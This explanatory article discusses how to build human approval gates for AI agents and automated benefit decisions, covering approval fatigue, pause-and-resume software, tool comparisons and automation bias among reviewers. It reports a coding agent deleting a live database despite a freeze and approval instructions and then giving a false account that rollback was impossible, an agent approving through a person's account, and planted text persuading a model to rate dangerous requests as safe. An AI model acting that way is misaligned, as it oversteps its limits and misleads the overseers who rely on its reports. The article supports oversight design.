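A threshold gives reviewers fewer cases and more time for each, here 37.5 minutes for each of the 800. Whether claimants benefit depends on how much the extra time improves the reviews. If reviewers would catch half the errors at 15 minutes a file, reviewing every case saves 100 payments. With the threshold, reviewers see only 140 of the 200 errors and must catch more than 100 of them to do better. The other 60 claimants lose their payments because no one reviews their cases. The threshold also has to be based on a suitable measure. One based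 on payment size would skip small payments, even though a small payment may be most of a claimant's income.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends this policy for AI agents in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. An agent may read data without approval, but low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. AWS recommends sorting requests by fixed rules, because text planted in the agent's documents could persuade a language model that has also read them to rate a dangerous request as safe. The same risk exists in an office that lets a model decide which claims a human reviews. AWS also advises adjusting the thresholds when the records suggest that reviewers are tiring.

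Sampling is the policy that takes the least effort, and it usually means reviewing cases afterwards. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw a chat assistant that helped 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The lecturer used that feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Changes to their screens eased the monotony but not this doubt, which the researchers attributed to the missing link between feedback and the assistant's behaviour.

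A sample can't protect the people outside it, and British law treats decisions about them as having had no human involvement. A sample can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one case in 200, a random sample of 100 has only about a 39% chance of including an affected case. But a sample can estimate how often the ungated decisions are wrong, which a threshold alone can't do. The office could read 100 random files from the 1,200 below the threshold each month. If about five were wrong, it could estimate that about 60 people below the threshold were wrongly losing their payments each month.

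### Agents that ask permission for every small step

With coding agents, the capacity problem falls on a single user. The agents may ask for approval before they run a command or change a file, so one user can face hundreds of requests in a day. A tired user starts approving them by habit, which researchers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97% by August 2026. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment in the 2026 article comes closer to proof. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused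 about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and engineers guarding a live system may be more careful. Both are reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure holds elsewhere, but neither explains the decline as the number of prompts rose, although testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw few.

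Users describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

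Even a careful reader may be unable to judge an approval prompt, because it may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Like the benefits office's early filter, the script can take effect before the process reaches a later gate, so a gate on deletions is no use if the script has already deleted the files.

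### Fewer, weightier stops

These findings support asking for human input less often and about larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a single command out of context. The gap probably overstates the benefit of asking about plans, since a user may reject a plan over taste, and nobody has shown that users catch 39% of dangerous plans.

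Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues against requiring people to approve every action. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the rise could also reflect harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow or excessive. Users who turn on full automatic approval give up the gate and rely on a veto window, so their protection depends on noticing problems in time.

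The best evidence against simply cutting the number of prompts is an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group answered a prompt for every action. A second answered only the prompts that a model passed on. A third first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

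People with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, against 60% for people asked to approve every action. The rules themselves let few of these actions through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 at the prompt. The group with the model's filter saw an average of 10 prompts and blocked 54%. So in this study, people who answered fewer prompts did not answer them better. The session lasted about 11 minutes, probably too short for fatigue to set in, and Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group without random assignment. Still, it would be unwise to assume that people who see fewer prompts will review each one more carefully.

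Removing prompts also means nobody sees the steps in between. Auto mode lets Claude Code read files and edit them inside the project without any check, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. An automated classifier judges the riskier actions. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. The company concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

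A team can limit its losses by having a person approve the few steps that nobody can reverse. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, though its own model classified them. If that share held for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a user would have about eight to judge, which would take 80 minutes at ten minutes each. Reading private data also has to count as irreversible, because the disclosure can't be undone. AWS advises limiting any standing approval for the remaining steps to one specific command or resource, and making it revocable. The team can then read a random sample of the steps it no longer approves individually, as the benefits office does below its threshold.

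## Building the pause and the resumption

Once an organisation has chosen a stopping point, it needs software that can't continue past it without an answer. Telling an AI agent to wait isn't enough. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a Replit coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. The agent did this during a "code and action freeze" and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. SFist (2025) also mentions an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

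Those instructions were only text that the model processed along with the rest of its input. The agent had working access to the live database, and no other program checked whether anyone had approved the command, so the deletion went through.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated an apology that included the claim that it had "panicked". Its output also included the claim that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data by hand. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, still describes the loss as permanent. An agent's explanation of its own failure is generated text like any other, so an investigator needs logs that the agent doesn't write.

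In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quotes its chief executive, Amjad Masad. The separation limits what the agent can reach even if the model ignores every instruction. Replit also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The benefits office can do something similar and still let approved actions through. Its model writes recommendations but has no password for the payment system. A separate program, the executor, holds the password and stops a payment only if it finds a valid approval in the database.

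### Six states and the permitted moves

The executor needs an unambiguous way to tell whether an approval is valid. The simplest way is to give each pass through the gate one of six states and allow only certain transitions between them.

| From | To | What causes the move |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Waiting | The process reaches the gate and saves a checkpoint |
| Waiting | Approved, changed or rejected | An authorised reviewer gives a valid answer |
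| Waiting | Expired | The time limit passes |
| Approved | Running | The executor confirms that the proposal still holds, and acts |
| Approved | Expired | The facts have changed since the proposal |
| Changed | Waiting | The software turns the reviewer's changes into a new proposal |
| Rejected | Running | The process continues without the action |
| Expired | Waiting | The case goes to another reviewer, or back with a new proposal |
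| Expired | Running | The process continues without the action |

The table has no direct move from waiting to running, so the action can't start just because nobody answered. It also has no move from expired to approved, so a late answer can't revive an old proposal. The changed state lets a reviewer reduce a payment instead of stopping it.

In pseudocode, the gate looks like this:

```
process reaches gate:
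    proposal = exact action + evidence version + software version
    hash = fingerprint(proposal)
    save checkpoint (state WAITING, proposal, hash, deadline)
    notify reviewer, then stop

answer arrives:
    refuse it unless the reviewer has signed in and may decide this case
    refuse it unless it has the required form and carries the same hash
    in one transaction:
        refuse it unless state is WAITING and the deadline lies ahead
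        write the decision record
        state = APPROVED, CHANGED or REJECTED

deadline passes:
    in one transaction:
        if state is WAITING: write the record; state = EXPIRED

process resumes:
    if APPROVED and the evidence has changed: write the record; state = EXPIRED
    if APPROVED: execute the proposal under the gate's ID; write the result
    if CHANGED:  build a new proposal and return to the gate
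    if REJECTED: continue without the action
    if EXPIRED:  escalate, re-propose, or continue without the action
```

A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. The software can't mark a case approved and then fail to store who approved it, because both changes belong to the same transaction. If the software rejects an answer, the gate keeps waiting for a valid one, so a mistyped form doesn't harm the claimant.

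### Saving the case and freezing the proposal

Suppose the model recommends stopping a claimant's payment. Before notifying a reviewer, the software should save a checkpoint with the case, the point the process has reached and the results so far. The checkpoint should be in a database, not in the program's memory, because the server may restart before anyone answers. If the software notified the reviewer first, the reviewer could answer before there was a checkpoint to resume from.

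*Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example from Temporal, which makes software for long-running processes, describes an agent that can wait this way for hours, days or indefinitely without using any computing power. Its time limits survive disruptions. The checkpoint needs protection, however. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), notes that the saved state includes the application's own data and warns developers not to leave secrets in it. The saved state also holds the approvals, so someone who can edit it may be able to forge one. In the benefits office, the model and the reviewers should not be able to write to it directly.

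The software also freezes the proposal, which must specify one action against one claimant, its date, the reasons for it and the evidence in the file at that moment. "Stop payment" alone is too vague for the reviewer to approve. The software computes a hash of the proposal's text, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the date.

The reviewer's screen must also take its text from the frozen proposal. If it shows a summary that a model wrote separately, the reviewer may approve the summary while the executor carries out something else.

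### Who is answering

The notification should link to a page where the reviewer must sign in. Many systems let the reviewer answer in the message itself, which is convenient but makes the record much weaker.

Step Functions is an AWS service that runs processes as a series of steps. AWS's tutorial *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions* shows how to build a process that emails a reviewer one link to approve and another to reject. The links require no sign-in, so anyone with the email can answer. When someone approves, the process stores "Task approved by" and the email address that the developer entered during set-up, so the reviewer's address is recorded even if a colleague clicked the link in a forwarded email. Software that scans links for viruses could also approve the request just by opening the link.

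Kehoe, in *Using callback URLs for approval emails with AWS Step Functions*, builds a similar process with single-use links. The links don't identify who used them, and the name in the rejection message again comes from the data that started the process. Both are teaching examples, and a developer could add a sign-in. An auditor who finds a name in an approval log should still ask whether it came from a signed-in session or from a setting.

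Elastic, a company whose software searches and monitors business data, offers approval links in the chat service Slack that people can use without signing in. Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows* warns against using them for destructive or hard-to-reverse actions. The links are on by default, and an administrator has to change two settings to disable them.

Signing in identifies the account that answered. When the answer arrives, the software must also check that this account is allowed to decide this kind of case, because the reviewer may have changed jobs since the notification. Neither check would have caught the coding agent that submitted approvals through Manji's account, so agents must not have reviewers' passwords.

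### The form of the answer

The software should accept only answers that it can interpret in exactly one way. If the code checks only whether the answer field is empty, it will treat "no" as an approval.

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building processes as a graph of steps, lets a developer specify the form of the answer in advance, for example a yes-or-no field, a note and an amount. According to LangChain, the software checks answers against some kinds of description but not all. If the developer supplies the description in JSON Schema, a common format, LangGraph passes it on for display but doesn't check the answer, so a form that looks strict on the screen can accept any answer.

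In Strands Agents, another toolkit for building agents, the approval handler accepts "y", "yes" or a true value. A developer can require more, such as having the reviewer type "confirm" (an example from Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*). This makes accidental approval less likely, but a reviewer can also learn to type the word by habit.

A reviewer who closes the window without answering has not rejected anything. AG-UI, a standard for connecting agents to user interfaces, therefore has separate statuses for answering a request and abandoning it. The status is "resolved" when the reviewer answers, with any refusal recorded in the answer, and "cancelled" when the reviewer abandons the request. The benefits office should leave a cancelled case in the waiting state, so that the log doesn't show a decision the reviewer never made.

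### Record first, then act

The software has to write the decision record before it acts, because a crash between the two steps is easier to repair in that order. If the executor stops a payment and the server crashes before writing the record, a claimant has lost money and the office can't show that anyone approved stopping the payment. If the server crashes after writing the record but before stopping the payment, the claimant still has the money and the record shows an approval without a result. A program can search for such approvals every few minutes and carry them out.

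Elastic's own example uses the less safe order. An AI model classifies a security alert, and an analyst approves isolating a computer from the network. The workflow isolates the computer and then adds a comment to the case with the decision and the analyst's notes and identity. If the process stops between those two steps, the case has no comment, although Elastic's history of the run may still contain the analyst's answer. The comment also uses the word "isolated" whenever the analyst approved, because the workflow bases it on that answer, not on the result of the action.

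Agno, another agent toolkit, offers the safer order, in which the decision is recorded before the run resumes. When a run pauses, Agno creates an approval record in a database, where the reviewer's software enters the decision. The run then continues without anyone sending the decision again, so the agent acts on the same entry the auditor will later read.

The office needs a second log entry, made after the action, that records what actually happened. Without it, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether an approved stop took effect or the payment system rejected it.

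### Approving one exact proposal

An approval should cover only the frozen proposal. The hash enforces this if the reviewer's answer includes the hash of the text on the screen, and the executor recomputes the hash before acting and doesn't act if the two differ. Manji's check on the exact version of each code change follows the same principle.

The hash covers only what the proposal contains. If an agent proposes to run a setup script and the software hashes only the command, someone can rewrite the script after the approval without changing the hash, so the proposal has to include the script's contents. A matching hash also doesn't show that the reviewer read anything.

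The OpenAI toolkit ties an approval to the ID of one call, meaning one request by the agent to use one tool. A developer can use an "always approve" option to extend the decision to every later call of that tool in the same run. In OpenAI's example, the tool cancels customers' orders, so a person who approves one cancellation this way also approves any later ones in that run. Strands Agents has a similar option, in which the user answers "trust" and sees no more prompts for that tool during the session, though the developer can exclude particular tools. These options reduce fatigue, but each later action goes ahead without a reviewer, and the log should record that.

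In some sample code, the approval prompt doesn't show what the user is approving. In Strands Agents' example of approving several file deletions together, the prompt names the tools but not the files, so a user would have to approve "delete_files" without knowing which files will be deleted. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* has better guidance for security work. It recommends giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it.

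If the reviewer changes the proposal, the software should build a new one with its own hash and return it to the gate, where the same reviewer can confirm it in a few seconds. This confirmation also lets the reviewer see how the software interpreted the change. LangChain gives similar advice for outside approval systems: a changed request needs a new job and must not overwrite the old one.

### When nobody answers

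The tools differ in how long they wait. LangGraph waits indefinitely, and Step Functions waits for up to a year. In some versions of Elastic, an approval step fails after 24 hours and a form after 72. In others, a form waits until someone answers or the whole workflow times out. An upgrade could therefore impose a deadline that nobody in the office chose.

When time runs out, the process can refuse the action, escalate the case or proceed. If it proceeds, the gate is a veto window, even if the screen calls it something else. Suppose all 2,000 of the office's recommendations arrive on a Monday morning with a 72-hour limit. The five reviewers together handle 100 cases a day, so they answer 300 and the other 1,700 expire. If the software proceeds, it stops 1,700 payments without review, about 170 of them wrongly. If it refuses, those 170 claimants keep their money, but the office also continues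 paying about 1,530 people who should not receive it until someone reviews their cases.

If a review times out, the usual advice is to refuse the action. OpenAI recommends that the system "fail closed", meaning that it blocks the action. An AWS pattern, Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow*, automatically rejects the request after 24 hours without a decision, and Temporal's example cancels the action.

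But refusing an action protects people only if the action is what would harm them. If the benefits office put a gate before paying new claims, an automatic refusal would leave applicants without money because a reviewer was ill, even though no person had decided to refuse them. In that case, the office should escalate the application, first to a second reviewer and then to a supervisor, and keep it open until someone answers.

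An expired case also needs its own label. If the office logged its 1,700 expired cases as rejections, the override rate would be at least 85%, even though no reviewer had read those files.

Step Functions offers two time limits, and only the ordinary one suits a human reviewer. The other, a heartbeat limit, ends the task unless the waiting program regularly signals that it is still working. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* recommends it to guard against stuck processes and uses ten minutes as an example. A reviewer sends no such signals, so a ten-minute heartbeat would end most reviews in the benefits office unless the review software sent the signals. The ordinary limit applies regardless of heartbeats, as AWS explains, and a time-out leaves an entry in the run's history. The approval tutorial sets that limit to one hour for the whole process, which is short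 for a reviewer with 20 files a day.

### When the facts change during the wait

The longer a case waits, the more likely the reviewer's approval is to rest on old information. Suppose a reviewer opens a claimant's file on Monday, a payslip arrives on Tuesday, and the reviewer approves the case on Wednesday from the page that was still open. The approval is genuine and the hash matches, but the evidence has changed since the reviewer opened the file.

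LangChain advises developers to read outside data again after a long pause, before any step that changes something. The benefits office can do this by giving each file a version number that rises with every new document. The proposal includes this number, and the executor compares it with the file's current number before acting. If the numbers differ because a payslip has arrived, the approval expires and the reviewer gets a new proposal with the payslip marked as new.

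Even then, a document could arrive in the instant between the comparison and the action. The office can close most of this gap if the payment system accepts an instruction to stop the payment only if the file is still at version 7.

The software can also change during the wait. If the office replaces the model while a case is paused, the case still contains the old model's recommendation, and the new program may be unable to read the old checkpoint. OpenAI recommends storing a version marker with the saved state so that the software can resume with matching code. Its JavaScript guide suggests installing two versions of the toolkit side by side. A short deadline avoids many of these problems because fewer cases are waiting at each upgrade.

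### Code that runs twice

A resumed process may rerun code that ran before the pause. LangGraph, for example, restarts from the beginning of the interrupted node, which is one step of the graph. If that step emails the claimant that a review has begun and then pauses, the claimant gets a second email when the reviewer answers.

Repeating the model's work can do more harm than sending a duplicate email, because it can undermine the approval. If one step asks the model for a recommendation, pauses for the reviewer and then carries the recommendation out, the model runs again when the step resumes. Language models often give a different answer the second time, and the approval then applies to a recommendation that the reviewer never saw. Comparing hashes catches this, but it is safer to have one step produce and save the recommendation and a second step pause for the reviewer.

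In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a team with code that had to run exactly once per pause asked how a step could detect that it was resuming. They had found an internal marker that shows this, but it also switches on when the software retries a failed step. They considered splitting each step in two, which they said "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". LangChain's documentation recommends such a split where possible, as well as making every action before the pause idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

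The action after the approval needs the same protection. If the executor stops a payment and then crashes before recording it, a retry will send the instruction again. This is harmless when stopping a payment, but retrying a repayment could send the money twice. The executor should attach the gate's ID to each instruction, and the payment system should ignore any ID it has already processed.

Two more LangGraph behaviors can make a gate fail. First, LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, the signal that programs use to report errors. If a developer has wrapped the step in code that catches all errors, that code also catches the pause, and the request never reaches a reviewer. Whether the action then goes ahead depends on what the error handler does next. Second, when one step asks several questions, LangGraph matches the answers to the questions by order. If the order changes between the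 pause and the resumption, a "yes" to a harmless question can be applied to a dangerous one.

In Strands Agents, the code that asked for approval also runs again when the agent resumes, and some attached code can run more than once for a single set of actions. Pausing one action doesn't necessarily pause the others, because in the Python version, tools running at the same time as the paused one still execute. If the benefits office's agent proposed to stop a payment and notify the landlord, and only the first needed approval, it could notify the landlord before anyone had approved stopping the payment. The developer can pause the whole set instead.

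### Two answers at once

If two reviewers open the same case, both may answer. In the pseudocode, the first answer moves the case out of the waiting state and the software refuses the second, all inside the transaction. Elastic requires each answer to include a token, a secret code that works only once. AWS documents that Step Functions returns an error when someone answers a task that has already closed. After a time-out, Step Functions issues a new token, so a link from the first attempt no longer works.

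Refusing the second answer settles which one counts, but the second reviewer may have been right. For example, one reviewer might approve a case at 10:02, and another might reject it at 10:03 because of a payslip the first overlooked. The software should keep the refused answer and alert a supervisor, who may be able to reverse the decision before the next payment date. The office can avoid most of these conflicts by assigning each open case to one reviewer.

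Letting the first answer settle the decision is wrong where the law requires two people, as the AI Act does for remote biometric identification. Such a process needs two gates in a row, and the second must reject answers from the account that answered the first.

### Five tools compared

The documentation of LangGraph, Elastic workflows, Strands Agents, Step Functions and the OpenAI toolkit, mostly in copies from November 2026, gives the following picture.

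| Tool | Where the paused case is | If nobody answers | On resumption | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | A checkpoint under a thread ID | Waits indefinitely | The interrupted step restarts from its beginning | Anyone the developer's application lets resume the thread |
| Elastic workflows | A run in the state "waiting for input" | The step fails after 24 or 72 hours; in some versions a form has no default limit | The next step runs | A user of Elastic's console, or anyone with a link if external links are on |
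| Strands Agents | Stored by a session manager, if the developer adds one | The developer has to set any limit | The code that asked for approval runs again | Anyone the developer's application lets respond |
| Step Functions | A run waiting for a token | The task fails at its time limit, or after a year at the latest | The next step runs | A program in the same AWS account that has the token |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Saved state that the developer stores | OpenAI advises blocking the action | The run continues from the interrupted point | The developer's application |

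Elastic and Step Functions suit a process like the benefits office's, with a fixed order of steps and a deadline for each case. The other three suit agents that choose their own next action, and they leave more to the developer. With any of the five, the office still has to decide which reviewers may respond to which cases.

Pausing doesn't guarantee that a human makes the decision either. OpenAI's documentation describes approval by "a person or policy", and for some tools a developer can supply code that approves requests immediately. One of its samples prints "Approval required" and approves every pending request in the next line. A Strands Agents sample answers "y" automatically, with a comment that a real application would collect the user's input there. If a developer copies either sample and forgets to replace the automatic approval, the log will record approvals that no person gave.

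Before launch, the office can test for these faults on invented claimants, using the kind of audit that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends. It should let one case expire, reject another, answer a third from two accounts, add a payslip to a fourth after its approval, and shut down the server just after a reviewer approves a fifth. Only the fifth claimant's payment should stop, and the system should carry out that stop only once.

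## Designing the reviewer's step so that judgement is exercised

A sound gate prevents payments from being stopped before a reviewer has answered, but it can't make the reviewer think. The office decides several things that affect how reviewers use their 15 minutes per file: when they see the recommendation, what else is on the screen, how much work each answer takes, and what happens to people who disagree with the model.

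### How strongly wrong advice pulls

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Wrong advice was three times as common in the experiment as it is in the benefits office, so the office's reviewers would have less reason to expect it.

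Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. About 70% did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 points.

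The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of good advice in the same three cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had a baseline, and wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below it.

Reviewers sometimes catch a model's errors. In the randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists oversaw a medical language model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (statements unsupported by the case) in 6.5% of its responses. The paper concludes that cardiologists usually identify such errors and that working with AMIE led to fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

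### The reviewer's own judgement, before or after the recommendation

A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may read the whole file as support for it. The usual remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), the experiment that later work usually cites. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises their finding that withholding information, or making people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. But the designs that worked best were often those that people found frustrating or cumbersome, as *An Experimental Comparison of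 Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes.

Dong Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the order of judgement and recommendation on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Yan randomly assigned 80 of them to judge each classroom scenario before seeing an AI recommendation, 80 to see the recommendation first, and 80 to work without AI. In each of 12 scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four rationales. The advice was misleading in six of the scenarios. In one of these, the advice rested on the inference that a pupil who rarely spoke in class was not engaged, although the pupil took notes and finished the work.

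When the advice was misleading, participants who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing the plan and rationale that a panel of experts considered right, and 0.4 times the odds of copying the advice completely. Both AI groups answered twice, so a second look alone can't explain the difference. When the advice was good, participants who judged first did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.82 (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), which could be chance or a real loss.

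A trial with American doctors gives less support to judging first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 doctors who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own with 43 who saw it afterwards. Those who saw it first averaged 85% and those who saw it afterwards 82%, against 75% for doctors who used only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did better by 8.9 points.

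The two results are consistent if the order matters mainly when the advice is wrong. Yan planted errors in half the recommendations. Everett and colleagues planted none, and their AI averaged 87% on its own, so a doctor who anchors on its advice will usually benefit.

The benefits office's model is right 90% of the time, so the office has to weigh both effects. Suppose that judging first lets reviewers catch 130 of the 200 wrong recommendations instead of 100, but also makes them reject 36 more of the 1,800 right ones. Thirty more claimants then keep money they are entitled to, and 36 more keep money they are not entitled to. The office may still prefer this, since it can review an overpayment next month, while a claimant who wrongly loses a payment may miss the rent. For a decision where both errors were equally harmful, the same numbers would count against judging first.

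Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could repeat the doctor's diagnoses. When the doctor went first, the AI received the doctor's answers before producing what was meant to be its own analysis. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A reviewer could easily mistake this repetition for independent confirmation. The office avoids this by freezing the recommendation before anyone opens the file.

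Forcing people to think first doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among participants who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. An office can't choose its reviewers on that basis, so it shouldn't assume that a technique effective on average will work for all five of them.

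The office's screen would open with the claimant's documents and a short form with four options: stop the payment, keep it, reduce it, or not enough information. Once the reviewer saved an answer, the recommendation would appear and the reviewer would give a final answer. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study took an average of 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, though this difference, too, was within the range of chance. At that rate, the change would use about 32 of the office's 500 reviewer hours a month.

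The people affected may care about the order too. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports a vignette experiment in which people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor looked at its output only after making an independent assessment. This finding concerns trust and doesn't show that the decision was better.

### Evidence the reviewer can check

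Many designers add an explanation to the recommendation to help reviewers, but the evidence that this helps is poor. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. It also cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task without it.

The reviewer's screen should give each reason as a claim about a particular document, with the document open beside it. To check a reason such as "Income pattern inconsistent with claim", the reviewer has to go through the whole file. Checking "The payslip of 3 May, page 4, shows earnings above the limit" takes a few seconds if the screen links to the page.

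Pointing the reviewer to page 4 draws attention away from page 11, where a letter may explain that the extra pay was a one-off. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which judges, law students and others gave more weight to the considerations that an algorithm emphasised, without realising it. The office can partly counter this by listing, above the model's reasons, the documents that the model did not use. Under European data-protection guidance, reviewers should consider facts that the model did not use anyway.

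A warning about doubtful recommendations seems to help more than an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another preprint, reports a trial with 72 doctors, all of whom had AI training. They judged six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained serious, deliberately inserted errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

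The rating came from other models, so it can help only with errors that those models detect. If they all misread the same kind of payslip, a wrong recommendation still gets a green light. Colours also signal which cases reviewers needn't check, as with the red-rated job applicants in the ICO's case study. The doctors in the trial had six cases and the office's reviewers have 20 a day, so the reviewers would be much more tempted to rely on a green light. A safer version would show a warning on doubtful cases and nothing on the others.

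### Reasons for agreement as well as rejection

Written reasons are meant to make the reviewer put the case into words. Many organisations ask for them only when the reviewer disagrees. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, uses a risk score to help staff decide which child neglect reports to investigate, and requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. Green lists this among the measures that agencies already use and researchers should evaluate.

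The side effect is that agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing. The benefits office's reviewers have about two and a half minutes left after reading a file. If an approval takes one click and a rejection takes a four-minute explanation, a reviewer who rejects two files a day falls eight minutes behind a colleague who approves all 20. A reviewer who is unsure about a file at the end of the afternoon then has a reason to approve it that has nothing to do with the claimant. This is an inference from the effort each answer takes, and the office could test it by giving each version of the form to half its reviewers.

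The simplest correction is to ask reviewers for the same short reason whether they accept or reject the recommendation, stating which document decided the case and what it showed. At a minute per file, this takes the office 33 hours a month. It works better if reviewers give the reason with their first judgement, before they see the recommendation, because rejecting it then takes no extra writing. Only reviewers who change their minds after seeing the recommendation answer a further question, which asks them to name the fact they had missed. This may make some of them stick to a wrong first answer, a risk that judging first already carries.

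The wording of the question also matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest prompts such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. This question is harder to answer with a stock phrase than a box marked "reason". But they offer it as a proposal, and reviewers who see the same question 20 times a day will probably develop a stock phrase for it too.

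### A minimum waiting time

A waiting time blocks the answer buttons for a set period, to prevent approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have thought about them. The argument for it is largely an analogy with the diagnostic time-out, in which a medical team stops to review together what it may have missed. But a reviewer working alone may spend the wait looking at a phone. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

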